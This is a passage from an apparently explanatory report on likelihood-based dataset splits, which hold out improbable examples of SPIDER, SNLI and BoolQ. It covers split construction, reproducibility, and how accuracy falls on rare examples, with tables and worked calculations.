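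| I | Of the vineyards that bottle Zinfandel, which has the oldest cellar? | 13 | −52 | 55 |
| J | What are the workshop addresses of the luthiers who trained in Cremona? | 13 | −68 | 187 |

With p = 0.4, four questions go into the evaluation set. Without length control, these are J, I, G and H, which have the lowest log-likelihoods. All four are long, and G and H are ordinary. The questions about curlers and the schooner stay in the training set because they are short.

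With length control, the five short questions form one bucket and the five long questions form another. The split holds out D and E from the short bucket and I and J from the long one. These are the four questions most readers would pick out as unusual.

Ranking by perplexity would hold out D, E, J and C. Three of the four are short, and the routine question about flights to Reykjavik replaces the question about vineyards. This is a small example of the over-correction that Godbole and Jia describe.

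The length-controlled version must still meet the constraint on SQL elements. The query for question I might find the oldest cellar by sorting the vineyards with ORDER BY, which none of the six training questions needs, so question I has to move to the training set. A natural replacement is G, which has the lowest score of the long questions already in the training set, and whose query only counts the rows that meet a condition. Other training queries also count and filter rows, so the constraint now holds. The evaluation set is now D, E, G and J, which is slightly less unusual than before.

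Finally, a random draw divides these four questions. It might assign D and G to development and E and J to testing. The task model trains on A, B, C, F, H and I.

### The size of the held-out sets

Godbole and Jia had to build their splits from examples with public answers. For SPIDER, they pooled the 7,000 training and 1,034 validation examples and left out 1,659 further training examples that came from older datasets. For BoolQ, whose official test answers are not public, they pooled the 12,697 questions in the official training and development sets. They removed 1,134 SNLI pairs that had no majority label, an empty hypothesis, or a note in place of the caption saying that the worker could not see the picture.

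| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | Share held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | 5,966 | 1,034 | 1,034 | 26% |
| SNLI | 549,018 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.5% |
| BoolQ | 7,617 | 2,540 | 2,540 | 40% |

These numbers stay close to the sizes of the original sets, but "tail" means something different in each dataset. SNLI's held-out pairs are the least likely 3.5%, while BoolQ's evaluation set reaches almost to the middle of the ranking, with a typical question at the 20th percentile. Partly for this reason, the effect of rarity may look smaller on BoolQ. A smaller p would give a rarer test set, but in a small dataset it would also leave fewer test examples, making the score less precise.

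Small values of p also make length control harder. A bucket must contain at least 29 examples before 3.5% of it is a whole example, and this applies to each label separately because of label balance. A builder who rounds down would therefore never hold out texts of very uncommon lengths. Merging neighbouring lengths into wider buckets solves this but makes the control less exact.

### The effect of the number of folds

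Godbole and Jia chose k = 3 arbitrarily, before running any task models, and later repeated the fine-tuned splits with k = 5. With k = 5, each scoring model trains on 80% of the dataset instead of two thirds. The table compares the two versions, both without length control. A correlation of 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship between the two sets of scores.

| Dataset | Correlation of scores | Held-out examples in common | Task model | Accuracy, k = 3 | Accuracy, k = 5 |
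|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | 0.90 | 80% | T5-base | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| BoolQ | 0.96 | 89% | ELECTRA-large | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| SNLI | 0.99 | 92% | ELECTRA-large | 82.6% | 84.0% |

SNLI's scores hardly change, because two thirds of such a large dataset is enough for fine-tuning. SPIDER's scores change more, and the swaps made to satisfy the constraint on SQL elements make its two evaluation sets differ further. The two sets still share 80% of their examples, far more than the 26% expected from two random selections of this size.

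Some of the agreement probably comes from length, since any language model gives long texts a low total likelihood. With length control, the overlap is smaller, at 77% on SPIDER and 89% on SNLI, and some accuracies change more. On the length-controlled splits, ELECTRA-large falls from 82.1% to 80.6% on BoolQ, and RoBERTa-base falls from 77.1% to 75.0% on SNLI.

Changes of one or two points on SPIDER mean little, because its test set has only 1,034 questions. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n examples is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is about 1.5 points for an accuracy of 66% on SPIDER. Chance alone could therefore account for the difference between 66.0% and 64.8%.

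### The effect of the scoring model

The main experiments use GPT-2-medium, the second smallest of GPT-2's four sizes. For SPIDER, Godbole and Jia also built every split with the next size up, GPT-2-large. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.99 with a prompt. The evaluation sets differed in 16% of their examples with fine-tuned scoring and in 10% with prompted scoring. T5-base had the following accuracies on the resulting test sets:

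| Scoring method | Split by GPT-2-medium | Split by GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned, length control | 71.3% | 69.7% |
| Prompted | 60.6% | 63.0% |
| Prompted, length control | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The largest change is a fall of 4.2 points on the fine-tuned split. This is more than the size of the test set would readily explain, although the evaluation sets share 84% of their examples. The prompted split is also 5.4 points harder than the fine-tuned one with GPT-2-medium, but 1.2 points easier with GPT-2-large. A claim that one scoring method gives harder tests would therefore depend on the scoring model.

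Godbole and Jia conclude that splits made with different language models should have similar characteristics. Their results broadly support this, since T5-base does worse on all eight of these splits than on a random one. The results are weaker evidence about language models in general, because the two scoring models have the same design, vocabulary and training text and differ only in size. Splits made with another developer's model could differ more.

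### Choosing a newer scoring model

GPT-2 is now very old, so a builder would probably want to use a newer model. The new model has to be autoregressive. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that perplexity is not well defined for models like BERT. The builder also needs the probability of every token, which is simplest to get from a model with downloadable weights. A version that has only been pretrained is safer, because further training as a chat assistant can shift a model's probabilities away from how people write and towards the style of its own replies. For languages other than English, Godbole and Jia suggest a multilingual model such as BLOOM.

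A new model usually comes with a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers create systematic differences in perplexity. Suppose two models both assign a question a log-likelihood of −60, but one cuts it into 20 tokens and the other into 15. The perplexities are about 20 and 55, although both models assign the question the same probability. Total log-likelihood avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

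Memorisation is a more serious concern. SNLI, SPIDER and BoolQ have been public since 2015, 2018 and 2019, so a recent model's training text may well include them. Strange examples that the model has memorised would then stay in the training set. The folds don't prevent this, because the exposure happened during pretraining. A builder can reduce the risk by choosing a model whose training text can be searched, or one that is older than the dataset. A builder can also compare the model's ranking with GPT-2's, because examples that move from GPT-2's tail to the recent model's head may have been memorised.

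### Details of the code and what to report

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a Python library with a function that follows Godbole and Jia's protocol, so builders no longer have to write all the code themselves. They still need to know what such a function computes, because software for language models often returns the average loss per token. Ranking by this average gives the same order as ranking by perplexity. To rank by total loss instead, the builder has to multiply the average by the number of scored tokens. According to splytters' *API reference*, its scoring function uses perplexity by default and the total only on request.

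When a text has no prompt, a model has nothing from which to predict the first token, so some models have a special start token. If a model has none, according to the documentation of ppllm, another scoring library, the calculation omits the first token and the average covers one token fewer. If a question began with "Zinfandel", the improbability of that word would then not count toward the question's score. Godbole and Jia's formats avoid the problem because a prompt or a marker always comes first. The scoring function in splytters leaves the first token out, and it places texts of fewer than two tokens at the far end of the tail because it cannot score them. A builder should inspect such texts, since a one-word question may be very common.

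These choices allow dozens of different splits of the same dataset, some harder than others. A builder who tried many and published the one with the largest fall in accuracy would exaggerate the difficulty of rare inputs. It is therefore better to fix the choices before running any task model, as Godbole and Jia did with k and the SNLI and BoolQ prompts. If several versions exist, the builder should publish results for all of them.

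To make a split reproducible, the builder has to report the exact version of the scoring model, the full prompt, the value of p and how length was measured. If the scoring model was fine-tuned, the report also needs the number of folds, the training settings and the random assignment of examples to folds. For a dataset like SPIDER, it should include how many examples were swapped between the training and test sets to satisfy the constraint, because each swap makes the test set a little less rare. It is safest to publish every example's score and split assignment, so that other researchers can use exactly the same test set or move the cut-off to see whether the results hold for a smaller and rarer tail.

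## Accuracy on rare and typical examples in three tasks

Godbole and Jia trained the same task models on likelihood splits and on random splits of the same size to measure how much harder rare inputs are. Every task model did worse on the likelihood splits, but by very different amounts.

### Design and results

For SPIDER, Godbole and Jia used two sizes of T5. For SNLI and BoolQ, they used two sizes each of RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the developers' recommended settings. They made three random splits of SNLI and BoolQ and averaged each model's accuracy over them. The table shows accuracies on the splits without length control. The last column is the relative error increase, which is the error rate on the fine-tuned split divided by the error rate on the random split, minus one.

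| Dataset | Task model | Random | Fine-tuned split | Prompted split | Relative error increase, fine-tuned split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | T5-small | 75.2% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 44% |
| SPIDER | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 60.6% | 59% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-base | 89.6% | 79.3% | 82.6% | 99% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.5% | 82.4% | 85.0% | 85% |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-base | 90.5% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 109% |
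| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 93% |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa-base | 74.9% | 71.6% | 72.4% | 13% |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 82.3% | 33% |
| BoolQ | ELECTRA-base | 78.8% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 22% |
| BoolQ | ELECTRA-large | 85.5% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 20% |

These results date from 2022 and 2023. The models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and each was trained on thousands of examples of its task.

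The comparison changes the training set as well as the test set. In a random split of SPIDER, about three quarters of the tail questions are in the training set, so the model trains on some unusual phrasing, but in a likelihood split it trains on hardly any. Accuracy therefore falls both because rare examples may be harder for any model and because these models trained on fewer of them. One could separate the effects by testing the models trained on random splits on tail examples alone, but Godbole and Jia give no such figures.

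Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones in the SNLI tail, but not reliably in the other two tasks. On SNLI, RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by 0.9 points on the random splits and by 3.1 points on the fine-tuned split. For ELECTRA, the difference grew from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Algayres and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests of small language models, where differences between architectures were much larger on rare words than on frequent ones. But on SPIDER, T5-base's lead over T5-small shrank from 3.4 to 1.8 points, and on BoolQ the larger model's lead grew for ELECTRA and shrank for RoBERTa.

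### How the headline figures arise

Godbole and Jia summarise their results as relative error increases of 59% on SPIDER, 93% on SNLI and 33% on BoolQ. All three figures come from the fine-tuned split, but each comes from a different task model:

- SPIDER, T5-base: the error rate rises from 21.4% to 34.0%, and 34.0 / 21.4 − 1 = 0.59.
- SNLI, ELECTRA-large: the error rate rises from 9.0% to 17.4%, and 17.4 / 9.0 − 1 = 0.93.
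- BoolQ, RoBERTa-large: the error rate rises from 15.6% to 20.7%, and 20.7 / 15.6 − 1 = 0.33.

The BoolQ figure is the largest increase in error among the four models. ELECTRA-large, the most accurate model on BoolQ, loses only 2.9 points of accuracy, a 20% increase in error. But on SNLI, two other models have larger increases than the headline figure. The SPIDER figure would have been 84% on the prompted split.

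Which task shows the largest effect depends on the measure. Of the three headline cases, SPIDER has the largest fall in accuracy, at 12.6 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for SNLI. SNLI has the largest relative increase in error rate because its error rate was so low to begin with. An 8.4-point fall from an accuracy of 60% would raise the error rate by only 21%.

Another option is to measure how much of its advantage over a constant answer a model loses. Label balance keeps this baseline at about 33% on SNLI and 62% on BoolQ in every split. ELECTRA-large's lead over the baseline falls from 57.7 to 49.3 points on SNLI and from 23.5 to 20.6 on BoolQ. By this measure, the two tasks look much more alike:

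| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned split | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 8.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Relative error increase | 93% | 20% |
| Share of the lead over a constant answer lost | 15% | 12% |

The relative error increase is useful to anyone correcting a system's mistakes, because it shows how much extra work rare inputs would cause. The lead over a constant answer is probably fairer for comparing tasks with different numbers of possible answers.

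Relative increases are also sensitive to small changes in a low error rate. ELECTRA-large's average error on the three random SNLI splits was 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The relative increase would have been 126% instead of 93% if that average had been one standard deviation lower (7.7%), and 69% if it had been one higher (10.3%). Accuracy almost certainly fell, but 93% is only a rough estimate of the relative increase in error.

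The drops on BoolQ could more easily be due to chance. With 2,540 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy around 83% is about 0.75 points, and ELECTRA-large's drop of 1.8 points on the prompted split is not much more than twice that. All four models did worse on both versions of the split, which is some evidence against chance, but they answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

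### How people did on the same kind of examples

If rare examples are harder for people too, a model's lower accuracy on them is weaker evidence that it has failed to learn the language. Godbole and Jia estimated human accuracy from the tenth of SNLI's pairs that have five labels. The estimate was 88.7% on the random splits, 83.6% on the fine-tuned split and 85.2% on the prompted split.

Accuracy fell more for models than for people. On the fine-tuned split, it fell by 8.1 to 10.4 points for the four models and by 5.1 points for people. All four models were above the human estimate on the random splits and below it on the fine-tuned split. On the prompted split, only ELECTRA-large stayed above the human estimate, by 0.7 points. But the human error rate rose by 45% on the fine-tuned split, about half of ELECTRA-large's increase, so some of the difficulty is not specific to models.

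The human estimate probably measures agreement among annotators. Bowman and colleagues found that an individual annotator's label matched the majority label 89.0% of the time, which is close to the estimate of 88.7%. On such a measure, a pair scores 100% if all five people agree and 80% if one dissents, so a fall from 88.7% to 83.6% would mean that the average number of dissenters per pair rose from about 0.57 to 0.82. People might disagree more about rare hypotheses because the inference is harder, the wording is ambiguous or the pair contains a mistake. The estimate does not show how well a careful reader could do.

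The comparison between people and models is also somewhat uneven. Every pair in SNLI's official test set has five labels, but Godbole and Jia drew their test sets from the whole dataset, where most pairs have only the label of the worker who wrote them. When Bowman and colleagues collected more labels, the majority disagreed with the writer in 6.8% of cases. Some of the models' correct answers were therefore probably marked wrong because the pair was mislabelled. If writers' labels are less reliable for unusual hypotheses, mislabelling would exaggerate the models' fall in accuracy on them.

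Models also tend to make errors where people disagree. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model than those in the table, had labelled incorrectly. All 40 involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation. The researchers also found that models were more accurate when people agreed, using a collection that has 100 human labels per example and covers parts of SNLI and two other datasets.

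Likelihood splits seem to select fewer disputable pairs than adversarial filtering. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports experiments that removed the SNLI pairs easiest to predict from a model's internal representations. In the hardest version, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, about twice the fall on the fine-tuned likelihood split.

### Shortcuts in the hypothesis

A model can do well on SNLI without comparing the two sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%.

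This works because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. For entailment, they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". For neutral pairs, they often added a reason or purpose and tended to write longer hypotheses. Clues to contradiction seem to be the strongest. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions, compared with 0.62 for neutral pairs and 0.58 for entailments.

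Godbole and Jia trained RoBERTa-large on the hypotheses alone, and its accuracy was 70.2% on the random splits, 64.6% on the fine-tuned split and 67.2% on the prompted split. The clues in the hypotheses are therefore less useful in the tail, but they still help, since 64.6% is nearly twice the accuracy of guessing.

The weaker clues can explain only part of the full model's fall in accuracy. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy is 5.6 points lower on the fine-tuned split. Suppose that RoBERTa-large, given both sentences, is more accurate on the pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets right than on the others, and that its accuracy within each group is the same in every split. Even if it got every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 5.6 points, which is less than the actual fall of 8.1 points.

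A more realistic estimate is much smaller. Gururangan and colleagues found that DIIN, a strong system at the time, was 93.4% accurate on pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% accurate on the rest. With that 20.7-point difference, the change in the mixture of pairs would lower accuracy by only about 1.2 points. RoBERTa-large must therefore have become less accurate within at least one of the groups, whether because of the rare language itself or because the remaining clues were misleading.

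The scoring prompt for SNLI probably helps weaken the clues, because it includes the correct label. A neutral hypothesis with wording typical of contradictions is therefore more likely to end up in the tail, and a hypothesis-only model is more likely to get it wrong. Fine-tuning should strengthen this effect, because GPT-2 can then learn which words go with which label. This would explain why the hypothesis-only model did worse on the fine-tuned split than on the prompted one. The drawback is that mislabelled examples would also collect in the tail, because a wrong label tends to make a hypothesis look improbable.

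Datasets written by language models can have the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that BERT, trained on SNLI hypotheses alone, reached 72% accuracy on SNLI and 88% on pairs whose hypotheses GPT-4 had written. A likelihood split made from model-written data therefore also needs a hypothesis-only baseline.

### Why the gap differs between tasks

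Some of the difference comes from the sizes of the held-out sets. BoolQ's evaluation set is so large that about 40% of the questions in a random test set also belong to the tail. If ELECTRA-large answered 82.6% of those correctly, as it did on the fine-tuned split, it would need 87.4% accuracy on the head to reach its overall 85.5%, and the difference between head and tail would be 4.8 points instead of 2.9. For SNLI, where the tail is only 3.5% of the dataset, the same calculation raises the difference from 8.4 to 8.7 points. These estimates may be too high, because a model trained on a random split has seen some tail examples and might do better on them. Even so, the comparison with random splits understates the gap more for BoolQ than for SNLI.

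The number of possible answers matters too. A model that misunderstands a SPIDER question will almost never produce the right query by luck, but on BoolQ it can answer "yes" and be right 62% of the time. If a model stopped understanding 10% of the inputs, all of which it had previously answered correctly, and guessed instead, its accuracy would fall by about 10 points on SPIDER, 7 on SNLI and 4 on BoolQ.

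Nobody seems to have tested the other possible explanations. One is that exact matching exaggerates the gap on SPIDER. If unusual questions allow more ways to write a correct query, exact matching would reject more correct queries in the tail. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) also uses execution accuracy, which depends on the results of running a query. Godbole and Jia report only exact matching, so their figures cannot show whether it exaggerates the gap.

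On BoolQ, the difficulty may lie mostly in the inference from the passage, which the question's likelihood does not measure. The passage may directly state the answer to an oddly worded question but require a subtle inference for a plainly worded one. If this is common, sorting questions by likelihood would do little to separate easy examples from hard ones.

Godbole and Jia acknowledge that the gap on BoolQ is small and that they cannot guarantee a much harder test on a new dataset. They recommend other kinds of evaluation in such cases.

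### Later results

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these experiments with current models, which would probably be much more accurate on SPIDER. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, an agent based on OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview solved 91.2% of the tasks in the original SPIDER and 17.0% of those in its much harder successor, Spider 2.0. The 91.2% is not directly comparable with T5-base's 78.6%, because Godbole and Jia used their own splits, but it suggests that T5-base's 66% accuracy on the tail reflects that model's limits more than what is possible on SPIDER.

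*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) also uses Godbole and Jia's definition of the tail, but applies it to new statements rather than an existing dataset. The researchers used language models to generate inference statements from logical rules. At each step, they ranked the candidates by their likelihood under Llama-7B, keeping improbable ones for the tail and probable ones for the head. One head statement is that if an organisation has a branch in the Great Lakes Region, it has an office in North America. The corresponding tail statement replaces these places with the Tarapacá Region and South America.

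The researchers tested models on about 3,800 of these statements. They gave each model every statement in 13 wordings and counted a statement as correct only if the model got all 13 right. GPT-4's accuracy was 23.6% on the head and 18.7% on the tail. People, who judged each statement in a single format and could use search engines, got 83.1% and 82.4%.

The researchers report a 21% drop for GPT-4, meaning that its accuracy fell by about a fifth of its original value. Its error rate rose from 76.4% to 81.3%, a relative increase of about 6%, so the 21% is not comparable with Godbole and Jia's 59%, 93% and 33%. The stable human result is also hard to compare with the one on SNLI, because a search engine can supply missing facts. Many of the tail statements are about obscure places, drugs and objects, so they test knowledge of rare facts at least as much as the ability to process rare sentences.

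## What makes the held-out rare examples harder

A model might do worse on the tail of a dataset for at least three reasons. The tail examples may be longer or more complex. They may be hard for another reason, such as requiring uncommon knowledge, and would then stay hard whatever the model had trained on. Or the model may fail because a likelihood split leaves few similar examples in its training set, in which case training on rare examples should help. Godbole and Jia have fairly good evidence on length and complexity, but their experiments do not distinguish between the other two explanations.

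### Length

If accuracy rises with length control, length was part of the problem. The table shows accuracies with and without this control.

| Dataset | Task model | Random | Fine-tuned split | With length control | Prompted split | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | T5-small | 75.2% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| SPIDER | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 60.6% | 73.5% |
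| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.5% | 82.4% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| SNLI | Human estimate | 88.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 78.9% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| BoolQ | ELECTRA-large | 85.5% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 81.9% |

Question length accounts for much of the added difficulty on SPIDER. When the splits control for length, the gap between T5-base's accuracy on the random split and on the likelihood split shrinks from 12.6 to 7.3 points for fine-tuned scoring, and from 18.0 to 5.1 for prompted scoring. The prompted split changes more because its tail has more long questions; fine-tuning GPT-2 on SPIDER weakens the link between length and likelihood. Godbole and Jia also made a split that held out the longest questions, and T5-base's accuracy on it was 50.0%.

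This does not show that long questions are hard in themselves. When length isn't controlled, the training set also lacks long questions, and earlier research found that text-generating models trained on short inputs do poorly on longer ones. T5-base might do much better on long questions if it had trained on more of them.

On SNLI and BoolQ, length control makes the splits slightly harder. Across four task models and two scoring methods, accuracy falls in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than two points. The exception is ELECTRA-base, which gains 0.2 points on BoolQ's fine-tuned split. A likely explanation is that some hypotheses and questions are in the tail only because they are long. Length control returns these to the training set and holds out shorter, stranger ones instead.

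By contrast, the human estimate on SNLI rises with length control, by 0.8 points on the fine-tuned split and 1.2 on the prompted one, so the length-controlled pairs are harder for models even though people agree on them slightly more. The clues in the hypotheses did not become weaker either, since RoBERTa-large trained on hypotheses alone scored 64.6% on the fine-tuned split both with and without length control, while the full model lost 3.2 points.

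### Rare words, syntax and reading level

Godbole and Jia also looked for other differences between the training and development sets. They did not examine the test sets because they wanted to keep them unseen.

They began with rare words, which occur at most once per million words. A long question is more likely than a short one to contain a rare word by chance, so they measured the share of all words that were rare. They also computed this share for 500 random splits of SPIDER. The likelihood splits had more of SPIDER's 561 rare words in their development sets than chance would produce, especially with prompted scoring. Length control raised the share further, because a short question must be improbable for some reason other than its length. The results on SNLI were similar.

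For syntax, they used a parser to draw each sentence as a tree, with the whole sentence at the top and its phrases branching off below. They measured the tree's depth and its Yngve score, which is roughly the average number of left branches between the top of the tree and each word. A sentence with a long subject, such as "The man in the red hat by the door is waving", has a high score because the reader must keep track of the unfinished sentence until the verb.

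SPIDER's held-out questions were more complex than its training questions on all these measures, and length control reduced the difference. On SNLI, the held-out premises and hypotheses also had higher Yngve scores than the training ones. With length control, the difference disappeared for premises, and the held-out hypotheses had simpler syntax than the training ones. Complex syntax in the hypotheses, at least as the Yngve score measures it, therefore cannot explain why the length-controlled splits are harder for models.

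Godbole and Jia call this result surprising. One possible explanation for the result is that complex sentences contain many words that are easy to predict, such as "who", "that" and "of". If two hypotheses have the same length, the one with more nouns and fewer of these words will often have a lower likelihood and a simpler structure.

They also computed the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school grade needed to read a text:

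grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Held-out SNLI sentences had higher readability grades, and controlling for length reduced this difference but did not remove it. If sentence lengths are nearly equal, the remaining difference must come mostly from longer words. Long words also tend to be rare, so this is probably the same effect that appeared in the word counts.

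None of these measurements shows that rare words cause errors, since Godbole and Jia do not compare accuracy on examples with and without such words. But they read some of RoBERTa-large's errors on the length-controlled fine-tuned split of SNLI, and several involved unfamiliar terms. One misclassified pair required knowing that a performer who jumps off the stage into a crowd of fans is crowdsurfing, and another required knowing that Lincoln Logs are a construction toy. Such pairs test knowledge as well as the ability to process an unusual sentence. A few other errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

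### How much harder SQL queries explain

Unusual questions in SPIDER also tend to need more complicated queries, even though the score ignores the query. SPIDER's own software rates queries as easy, medium, hard or extra hard, according to how many tables they join, how many calculations they perform and whether they contain other queries. Godbole and Jia compared T5-base's accuracy at each level on the development sets of the random and prompted splits, the latter without length control:

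| SQL difficulty | Share, random | Accuracy, random | Share, prompted | Accuracy, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22.5% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 81.3% |
| Medium | 40.9% | 82.3% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
| Hard | 20.1% | 78.4% | 23.3% | 60.1% |
| Extra hard | 16.4% | 62.9% | 25.4% | 52.5% |
| All | | 80.6% | | 64.8% |

If the mix of levels were the only difference, T5-base would have the same accuracy at each level on both splits. Its accuracy on the prompted split would then be the random-split accuracies weighted by the prompted split's shares:

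0.077 × 92.3 + 0.435 × 82.3 + 0.233 × 78.4 + 0.254 × 62.9 ≈ 77.15

The change in the mix therefore lowers the expected accuracy by about 3.5 points, from 80.6% to 77.15%. Accuracy actually fell by 15.8 points. At every level, T5-base did at least 10 points worse on the prompted split.

Godbole and Jia made a second projection for compounds, which are structures built from several parts of a query, such as one function placed inside another. A compound is novel if it never occurs in the training set. In the random split, 25.5% of development examples had a novel compound, and T5-base answered 61.4% of these correctly, compared with 87.1% of the others. In the prompted split, the share with a novel compound was 43.6%. The projected accuracy is

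0.436 × 61.4 + 0.564 × 87.1 ≈ 75.9

so novel compounds account for about 4.7 of the 15.8 points. The two factors probably overlap, because a complicated query has more parts that can form a new combination. Even if they did not overlap and their effects simply added up, they would account for 8.2 points, or about half of the gap.

Applying the accuracies from the prompted split to both mixtures reverses the calculation. SQL difficulty still accounts for 3.5 points, but novel compounds now account for 6.2, because accuracy fell much more on examples with novel compounds (15.9 points) than on the others (7.3 points).

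Both projections may understate how much of the gap comes from the queries, because they rely on broad categories. Two queries can both be "extra hard" even if one is much more complicated, so the projection misses any difference that arises because the tail contains more of the most complicated ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) found a large, related error for images. Models were 11.7 points less accurate on a new version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, even though its creators had tried to match the original on a measure of image quality. After the researchers remeasured quality and corrected for statistical bias, only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

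Neither projection accounts for question length. Length control removed 12.9 of the 18.0 points that T5-base lost on the prompted test set, so long questions probably cause much of the gap that the projections leave unexplained. Godbole and Jia did not repeat the projections on the length-controlled split, so it is unclear how much of the smaller gap there comes from the queries.

### The reverse splits

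Godbole and Jia made reverse splits, which test on the head, to check whether any division by likelihood would cause problems, whichever end of the ranking the test examples came from. The table compares these splits with the fine-tuned ones.

| Dataset | Task model | Random | Likelihood split | Reverse split | Likelihood split, length control | Reverse split, length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
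| SPIDER | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.9% | 71.3% | 81.5% |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-base | 90.5% | 80.1% | 96.6% | 78.4% | 97.4% |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 96.7% | 81.6% | 97.4% |
| BoolQ | ELECTRA-base | 78.8% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| BoolQ | ELECTRA-large | 85.5% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 82.1% | 86.8% |

Accuracy on the reverse splits is close to the random-split figure or above it. In relative terms, the gap between tail and head is largest on SNLI, where ELECTRA-large's error rate is 17.4% on the tail and 3.3% on the head. (In their discussion, Godbole and Jia compare 81.6% with 96.7%, but only the first of these figures has length control. The matching pairs are 82.6% and 96.7%, or 81.6% and 97.4%.)

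Godbole and Jia conclude that their splits are difficult because they require generalizing specifically to the tail. Their result does show that likelihood-based splits don't all harm accuracy equally. But the same result would occur if tail examples were simply harder and the choice of training data made no difference. Suppose any reasonably trained model got 97% of SNLI's most probable pairs right, 91% of the middle ones and 83% of the least probable ones. It would score 97% on the reverse split, about 91% on a random split and 83% on the likelihood split, very close to ELECTRA-large's actual scores.

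The SNLI result is some evidence for this second explanation. ELECTRA-large did better on the head than on a random test set, even though its training data excluded the head. The most probable pairs must therefore be easy for reasons other than familiarity, and the least probable pairs may well be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

### A design that separates difficulty from training data

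The missing experiment is to train a model on a random sample and test it on the tail. Together with the other combinations, this gives a two-by-two design, in which both training sets have the same number of examples and neither contains any test examples:

| Training set | Accuracy on typical examples | Accuracy on tail examples |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | A | B |
| Random sample | C | D |

The difference C − D measures how much harder the tail is for a model that has trained on a normal share of rare examples. D − B measures how much accuracy the model loses on the tail because its training set had none of them. Adding the two gives the whole gap:

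C − B = (C − D) + (D − B)

Suppose C is 90% and B is 80%. If D is also 80%, the tail is harder, and training on rare examples does not help. If D is 90%, the tail is no harder than other examples, and the whole ten-point gap comes from the training set. If D is 83%, difficulty accounts for seven points and the training set for three. A shows whether training only on the head makes the model worse in general or only on rare examples.

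The published results give B and something close to C, but not D. A researcher could also match the typical and tail examples by length and SQL difficulty. Any remaining difference between C and D would then be due to other kinds of difficulty.

The training sets need to be equal in size because the number of examples can affect accuracy. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) controlled for this when comparing a model trained on easier mathematics problems with one trained on all the problems. The easier levels contained about 45% of the problems, so the researchers also trained a model on a random 45%. It did worse than the model trained on all the problems, so the smaller amount of data could not explain the advantage of training on easier problems.

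A first estimate of D for likelihood splits would need no new training, because the test set of every random split already contains some tail examples. SPIDER's random test set of 1,034 questions should contain about 266, which would give a standard error of about 2.9 points at an accuracy of 66%. SNLI's three random test sets should contain about 1,050 tail pairs in all, which would give a standard error of about 1.2 points at 83%. Anyone with the saved predictions and likelihood scores could compute the accuracy on these tail examples.

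A statistical alternative is to divide up the loss in accuracy of a single trained model, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose. Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution and S a distribution of inputs common in both. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's expected errors on input x under the training and test distributions, and E_S means an average over inputs from S. The increase in error is then

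(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first bracket covers inputs that are harder but familiar from training. The second covers changes in which answer goes with an input, and the third covers inputs that are rare or absent in training. This decomposition works only if the training and test sets overlap, and in a likelihood split without swaps or length control, the two sets have no likelihood scores in common. A researcher would have to compare the examples by some other feature, such as length, and the result would depend on which feature they chose.

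### Studies with the same test examples and different training data

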